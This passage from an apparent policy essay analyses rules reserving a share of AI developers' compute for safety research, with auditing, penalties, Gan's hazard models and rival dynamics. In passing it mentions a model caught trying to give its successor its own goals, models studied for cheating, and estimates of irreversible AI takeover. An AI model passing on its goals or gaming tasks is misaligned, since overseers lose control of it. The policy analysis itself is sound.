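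None of these methods can show a project's purpose. Suppose one team trains a model on programming problems to make it a better programmer, and another trains the same model on the same problems to find out when it starts to cheat. The chips perform the same operations and draw the same power, and even a perfect attestation would identify the same program. The projects differ in what the researchers measure afterwards and how they use the results. AI Futures Project's publication rule avoids the problem by having auditors check only that the developer published the work, but most other versions of the reserved share still need a person to judge what the work is for.

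#### A domestic auditor has an easier job

Much of this technology is meant for agreements between countries. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) starts from the premise that such agreements may be politically feasible only if each state can tell whether the others are complying. A government cannot send its police to a data centre in a rival country, so it needs evidence that is hard for the rival to forge. In August 2026 Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, were still asking the US government to speed up development of verification tools for parties that do not trust each other.

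A domestic regulator can demand the original logs, enter the building, question staff under oath and prosecute anyone who destroys a record, so a domestic rule can reasonably start with ordinary auditing and add special hardware later. Espionage is also less of a danger than in arms control. War on the Rocks argues that in arms control each gain in assurance may expose strategically valuable information, which gives the other side a reason to resist inspection. A compute auditor will also learn trade secrets, such as the size of the next model, but it works under a confidentiality agreement and is not a competitor.

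### Whistleblowers and penalties

AI Futures Project suggests that if the government is willing to impose harsh penalties, interviewing potential whistleblowers and protecting them legally might be enough to verify how companies allocate compute, though it would prefer auditors with extensive access. Interviews are useful because employees know why a job ran, which auditors can't determine from the hardware. It would be difficult for a company to relabel 2,500 chips' worth of work without dozens of engineers noticing.

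OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best example. The public learned of its compute shortage from people who spoke to a reporter, not from an audit. Their accounts gave no exact percentage and came after OpenAI had disbanded the team, too late to help its research.

A lack of employee reports is even harder to interpret, because employees may have nothing to report or may be afraid of losing their jobs and their shares. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of that law, but only those whose job involves assessing or managing serious safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the scheduler and notices a false label might not qualify. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, there were signs in December 2026 that Congress might have the votes to protect AI staff more widely, but this was less certain than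 its support for measures against the theft of model weights.

AI agents may make whistleblowing less effective over time. The Business Times reports that in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. If a few managers can direct a large research programme through agents, far fewer people will know enough to report a false label. But agents leave transcripts of their instructions, and an auditor could learn more about a job's purpose from these than from most engineers' notes. A rule that relied on whistleblowers now would probably need to rely more on transcripts later, and would have to bar developers from deleting them.

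Penalties work only if they exceed what a developer can expect to gain from cheating. Suppose the example facility's developer secretly uses half its safety hours, or 21.9 million accelerator-hours a year, for capability research. At $3 each, those hours are worth about $66 million. If the developer places no value on the lost safety research and has a one-in-five chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed about $330 million to remove the expected profit. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation would not deter the developer even if it were certain to be caught, though the publicity might.

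Better auditing reduces the fine needed. If the chance of detection rose from 20 to 80 percent, a fine of about $82 million would have the same effect. A legislature that lacks auditors could therefore partly compensate with larger fines and rewards for people who report violations.

Honest people disagree about what counts as safety research, so a developer facing a $330 million penalty for a wrong label would avoid any project that might also improve its models, including some of the most useful safety work. It would be fairer to keep the heaviest penalties for clear violations, such as hiding chips, altering logs or punishing an employee who told the auditor the truth. When the only dispute is over a label, the auditor could remove the disputed hours from the reserved share and require the developer to make them up in the next quarter.

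## How large the share should be and who gives up the compute

A developer that gives safety research more of its chips has to take them from customers, capability research, or both. AI Futures Project would take them from capability research and also give customers more than they have now. In the standard case of Gan's economic model, the chips come from customers.

### The 70 and 25 percent minimums

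The full minimums that AI Futures Project proposed in August 2026 would reserve 70 percent of a developer's compute for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving 5 percent for capability research. At the example facility, this would shift most of the chips now used for capability research to other uses.

| Use | Chips now | Chips under the full minimums | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
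| Capability research | 50,000 | 5,000 | −45,000 |
| Safety research | 5,000 | 25,000 | +20,000 |
| Customers | 45,000 | 70,000 | +25,000 |

The large customer minimum is there so that companies can keep earning money while they do much less capability research.

The proposed starting point of about 5 percent for safety is far milder. The example facility already meets it, so it would not have to reassign any chips, and the main change would be the duty to publish. AI Futures Project wants the government and companies to try a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent soon, mostly to learn how to run one. It is confident about much stricter limits only from a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, when a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Its staff's median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether strict limits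 today would help.

The 25 percent figure is an example and isn't based on a calculation. AI Futures Project spent most of a week on the proposals and calls them tentative. When it projects their effects, it assumes that the published safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent of compute on capability research. The effective capability share would then be 10 percent, twice what the rule appears to allow.

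### Capping the risk instead

AI Futures Project would rather have the government cap each company's monthly risk, if assessors could estimate it well. One reason is that reserving a fixed percentage of compute delays progress mostly while models are still fairly weak. A delay is worth more later, when mistakes are more dangerous and the models can help with safety research.

A cap would also reward companies for reducing risk in ways other than going slower. Suppose a company catches a model trying to give its successor its own goals. The company could keep using that model under the compute minimums as long as it met the required percentages, but under a cap it would probably have to withdraw the model until it had a fix. A cap would also give the company a reason to spend more on monitoring, or to choose a less efficient design whose reasoning people can follow.

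The example cap of 1 percent a month is based on several guesses. AI Futures Project imagines assessors who expect full-speed development to take 18 months from the Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts at nearly every cognitive task. The assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that time at 75 percent, and think a cap could reduce it to about 40 percent without letting China get ahead. Dividing that 40 percent among three companies gives roughly 1 percent per company per month.

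This calculation holds only if the transition still takes 18 months. Three companies that each run a 1 percent risk every month have a combined risk of about 42 percent after 18 months, but about 60 percent after 30. A cap that slows companies down therefore has to average less than 1 percent a month to keep the combined risk at about 42 percent.

AI Futures Project concedes that a monthly cap has several weaknesses. It needs competent assessors, and companies would push them towards low estimates. A government could also use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked. A compute percentage is the same for everyone, and cheating on it is easier to prove. A monthly cap also gives companies little reason to fund research that might produce results only years later. These are good reasons to start with percentages, even if the eventual goal is a cap.

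### How Gan's model works

Gan follows one laboratory through the same 18 months, which he calls the takeoff period. The laboratory starts with the same split as the example facility. Its total compute doubles every six months, so a constant share provides more chips over time. The speed of capability research grows with the square root of its compute, and better models increase it further. Halving capability research's share of compute therefore slows it by about 30 percent at a given date and level of capability.

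Catastrophe means a permanent loss of human control over AI, and the hazard is the chance per month that it happens if it has not happened already. Gan writes it as

hazard = (*h* + *k* × pace of progress) × e^(−*S*).

Here *h* is the hazard from having the current model in use, *k* is the hazard from each step to a stronger model, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Both hazards rise as models become more capable, and safety knowledge scales both down. Knowledge gained in the first month still gives protection in the last month. If the hazards over the whole period add up to *H*, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

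The speed at which knowledge grows depends on the safety share *s*:

y(s) = ψ + (1 − ψ)(s/s₀)^α.

The starting share s₀ is 5 percent, and y is the speed of learning relative to the speed at that share. The fraction ψ is learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what staff find out by studying models already in use. The exponent α controls how quickly the returns to extra compute diminish. Gan sets both to one half. If the safety share doubles from 5 to 10 percent, then

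y = 0.5 + 0.5 × √2 ≈ 1.21.

Doubling the compute therefore speeds up learning by about a fifth. A 25 percent share, which provides five times the compute, speeds it up by 62 percent.

A regulator then chooses the shares of compute that minimize the total hazard, within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. No level of capability may be delayed by more than 12 months, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the laboratory. The value of services grows with the square root of the compute used to provide them, so the first limit allows customers' share of compute to fall from 45 to about 35 percent.

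### What a larger share buys

| Rule | Risk if full speed means 75% | Risk if full speed means 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Safety stays at 5% | 75% | 25% |
| Safety gets a constant 14.8%, taken from customers | 57.7% | 16.3% |
| Safety gets more early and less later, taken from customers | 51.0% | 13.8% |

Gan took the 75 percent risk as an input from AI Futures Project's example, and he treats it as the top of a range. He based the return to safety research on the same example, choosing the value at which a 12-month pause would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Doubts about those judgments therefore also apply to his risk figures.

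The early-weighted rule initially gives safety research more than a third of all compute, and the share falls to 5 percent at around month 15. A much simpler rule, which gives safety 25.8 percent for about the first 12 months and 5 percent after that, does nearly as well, with a risk of 52.1 percent. Reserving compute early takes less from customers because the laboratory has fewer chips then and its models are less useful to them. The knowledge gained early also protects against nearly all the danger still to come.

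This is almost the reverse of AI Futures Project's plan, which starts low and rises. The plans differ partly because they start at different times. The 5 percent phase could end before the takeoff period begins with the arrival of the Automated Coder. A law could raise the share until then and lower it later.

The rest is a real disagreement about when safety research is most productive. Gan's standard case assumes that researchers learn as much from a month of work at the beginning of the period as at the end. The best ratio of safety compute to customer compute would rise over time only if productivity grew more than about threefold during the period. That seems possible if AI agents take over much of the research. Gan's case for using more safety compute early also assumes that the rate of learning depends on the share of compute, not the number of chips. If researchers learn faster when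 they have more chips, part of that case disappears.

### Customers or capability research

Taking a chip from capability research rather than from a customer slows progress, so safety knowledge has longer to build up before models reach each dangerous level. In Gan's standard case, a chip taken from research reduces the hazard by 25 percent more than one taken from a customer, even though people also spend longer living with each model.

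Taking compute from capability research makes customers wait longer for better models. He assumes that this research ends once the best model is finished, so customers also wait longer for the chips it uses. If customers could use all those chips straight away, a delay would harm them a lot, and taking some of their compute now would do less harm. If they could not, a delay would do little harm, and capability research should give up compute as well. The break-even point is when customers can use 63.5 percent of all compute after the best model is finished.

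When customers can never use more than their original 45 percent, the best constant rule leaves their share unchanged. It cuts capability research from 50 to 40.7 percent and gives safety 14.3 percent. The risk falls to 54.8 percent, about three points lower than if customers had given up the compute, and the best model arrives a little over a month late.

The starting split also matters, because losing one percentage point of a laboratory's chips barely slows research that already uses most of them. Gan finds that when research's share is above 64 percent, the compute for extra safety work should come from capability research, even if customers could use every chip it gave up. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that Anthropic should slow its capability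 work before it rations its customers further.

The accounts support this, but only by a small margin. Excluding free users lowers the 73 percent figure to about 66 percent, which still includes internal use unrelated to research. The 2025 figure, which includes free users, was at least 62 percent, just below the threshold.

Who should give up the compute also depends on how quickly extra compute loses its value to customers. If returns diminish faster than under a square root, capability research should give it up in every case Gan describes, and if they diminish more slowly, customers should. He calls the assumed rate a choice about how to value services, not an estimate. A larger safety share also shifts the burden towards capability research, because losing each further chip hurts customers more once they have few left. The case for taking much of the compute from capability research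 is therefore stronger for a safety share near 25 percent than for one of 10 percent.

### Spillover and the unknown return

A legislature would have to choose a percentage before anyone knew how well safety research worked. Gan tests this choice with 13 versions of the technology. In some, safety research is more or less productive. In others, its lessons carry over poorly to stronger models, or it also improves capabilities. The regulator must pick one constant rule that stays within both limits in all 13 versions.

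In the ten versions without spillover, the chosen rule is never more than 0.3 percentage points worse than the best constant rule for that version. With spillover, it can be 5.9 points worse at the standard limit on lost services.

The regulator can reserve more compute for safety if safety research also makes models more capable. If the research turns out to be unproductive, customers still lose as much from the reserved chips, and the best rule that keeps their losses acceptable hardly changes. If the research also improves the models, customers get better models sooner, which makes up for some of their loss. A regulator who had known this could have reserved a larger share. Auditors who estimate capability gains would therefore help set the percentage as well as catch cheats.

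The productivity of safety research still matters. If it is a quarter of that in the standard case, the same rule lowers the risk only from 97.9 to 96.8 percent, though it is still about the best rule available.

No experiment has measured how much a given amount of safety compute reduces the chance of catastrophe. Researchers can measure whether a new training method makes a model lie less on a test, but nobody knows how much that lowers the chance of losing control. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that a risk cap has the same problem. In the paper's example, safety knowledge must reduce the final model's hazard about 57-fold to bring it under the cap. At the assumed productivity, this takes at least 17.2 months with every chip doing safety research.

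The regulator has 30 months in all, 18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, even spending all 30 months on it would not be enough, and the regulator would have to exceed its limit on either risk or delay. Reserving a fixed percentage of compute avoids that conflict because it sets no limit on risk. The developer then knows roughly when its models will arrive, but the public doesn't learn how dangerous they are until later.

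### Losing ground to a rival

A company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors without making anyone safer, as *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out, and countries face the same problem. Gan's allocation model cannot settle this because it has one laboratory and no strategic rival, only the 12-month limit on delay.

The full 70 and 25 percent minimums might not stay within that limit. According to his equation for research speed, cutting capability research from 50 to 5 percent would stretch the 18 months to about 33, a delay of 15 months. If the safety research advances capabilities as much as AI Futures Project assumes, the 18 months would become about 28, a delay of 10 months.

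A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), adds a foreign rival that starts six months behind and never chooses to slow down. At first, about four fifths of the rival's progress comes from picking up the leader's advances. If the leader stopped, the rival would have less and less to pick up, so it would take 12 months to catch up instead of six. A leader that keeps advancing can stay ahead for longer, provided it does not go too slowly. If the leader put a quarter of its compute into safety and only 0.5 percent into capability research, the rival would pass it after about 20 months.

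With 5 percent of compute for capability research and 25 percent for safety, the chance of a catastrophe caused by either country is 41 percent, compared with 80 percent if both race. This gives some support to AI Futures Project's numbers, and Gan attributes the lower risk to the large safety share. He also finds that the risk cap lowers the leader's own risk from 75 to 65 percent when there is no rival, but raises the combined risk from 80 to 97 percent when there is a racing rival.

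The cap fails because it slows the leader late, which lets an unrestricted rival catch up when models are most dangerous. AI Futures Project favors the cap because of this late slowdown. It would loosen the cap if China sped up, which partly addresses the problem, but the cap in the companion paper stays fixed.

These figures also assume that the danger from both countries ends as soon as one of them finishes. If both countries pause for 24 months, the risk is 7 percent under this assumption, but 79 percent if each country remains dangerous until it finishes. The ranking of the rules is therefore more informative than the percentages, though even the ranking could change with a different kind of rival.

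AI Futures Project also puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up with a halted United States, because so much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. It adds that the United States could speed up again if China came close, and that China might slow down for its own safety or join an agreement later.

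The most persuasive reply is that racing ahead could hand China better models, because American companies cannot yet keep a determined foreign government from stealing them. If these companies slowed down and improved their security at the same time, their lead might grow. In Gan's calculation, halving the rate at which the rival picks up the leader's advances gives the leader about three more months, and the combined risk falls by 11 points if the leader uses that time for a longer pause. Publishing safety research has the opposite effect, helping the rival catch up, whenever the results also improve capabilities.

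An agreement between the two countries would allow a longer slowdown, because the leader cannot safely pause alone for much longer than 12 months. A 12-month pause by both countries leaves the risk at 27 percent, only slightly below the 29 percent when only the leader pauses. *Who Can Say No?* reports that Amodei thinks the stronger forms of global agreement are unlikely, but it also points out that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

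#### Less regulated companies

Domestic rivals are easier to deal with because one law can cover every frontier developer. But an exempt company could catch up while the law holds the others back, which is another reason to count training spending as well as revenue when deciding which companies are exempt.

The 70 percent customer minimum could also shut out new competitors. A laboratory with 20,000 chips and only enough customers to keep 4,000 of them busy could not reach 70 percent of its whole fleet. If idle chips do not count, it could comply by running only about 5,700 chips and switching off the other 14,300. An established company with a queue of customers would meet the minimum easily. A safety minimum takes the same fraction from both, so it is easier to defend on its own than paired with the customer minimum.

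### A minimum that becomes a maximum

Once the law requires 5 percent, a safety team that wants 8 percent may be told that the company has already done its duty. Executives could also cite the legal figure when outsiders ask for more. Federal agencies often missed their small-business minimum, which suggests that some organisations treat a required share as a target and then fall short of it.

How much this matters depends on what developers would do without the rule. Anthropic's 6 percent of research compute is probably a bit less than 5 percent of all its compute, so even the lowest proposed minimum might require a small increase. The objection is stronger for a company that already does much more than the law would require.

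A law could forbid each developer from reserving a smaller share of its compute for safety than it did the year before. A company might then cancel an unusually large safety experiment because it would raise the next year's minimum. Basing the minimum on a three-year average would weaken that incentive. Announcing later increases in advance would also help, since a company that expects a 25 percent minimum has a reason to start hiring people and planning experiments while the minimum is still 5 percent.

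### Money or staff instead of chips

Safety research also needs people, and they may be scarcer than chips. Under the learning formula, if nine tenths of safety learning needed no dedicated compute, instead of half, doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent would speed up learning by only 4 percent. Gan finds that the compute for extra safety work should then come from capability research, regardless of what customers can use, because slowing capability research gives people more time to think. That would be a good argument for a slowdown, but it would do little to justify reserving more chips.

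A levy could pay for whatever is in shortest supply. Five percent of the example facility's compute is worth about $131 million a year at $3 an accelerator-hour. Assuming a researcher costs $300,000 a year, that would employ nearly 440 researchers. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. AI Futures Project lists taxes, subsidies and rules about human researchers among the alternatives it did not work out in detail.

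Requiring money instead of compute also has problems. An outside fund can hire excellent researchers but may be unable to make a developer let them study its newest model. A developer that has paid a tax can still use all its chips for capability research. If the developer spends the money itself, it can meet the target by giving its existing safety staff a raise.

A staff quota would be easy to game, because a company could count an engineer who works on safety one afternoon a week as safety staff. It would also become less meaningful as AI agents do more of the research, because agents use chips but aren't on the payroll. Compute is the better measure for large experiments and automated research. For other safety work, a law could let developers pay part of their minimum in cash, at the market price of the chips, into a fund that hires people.
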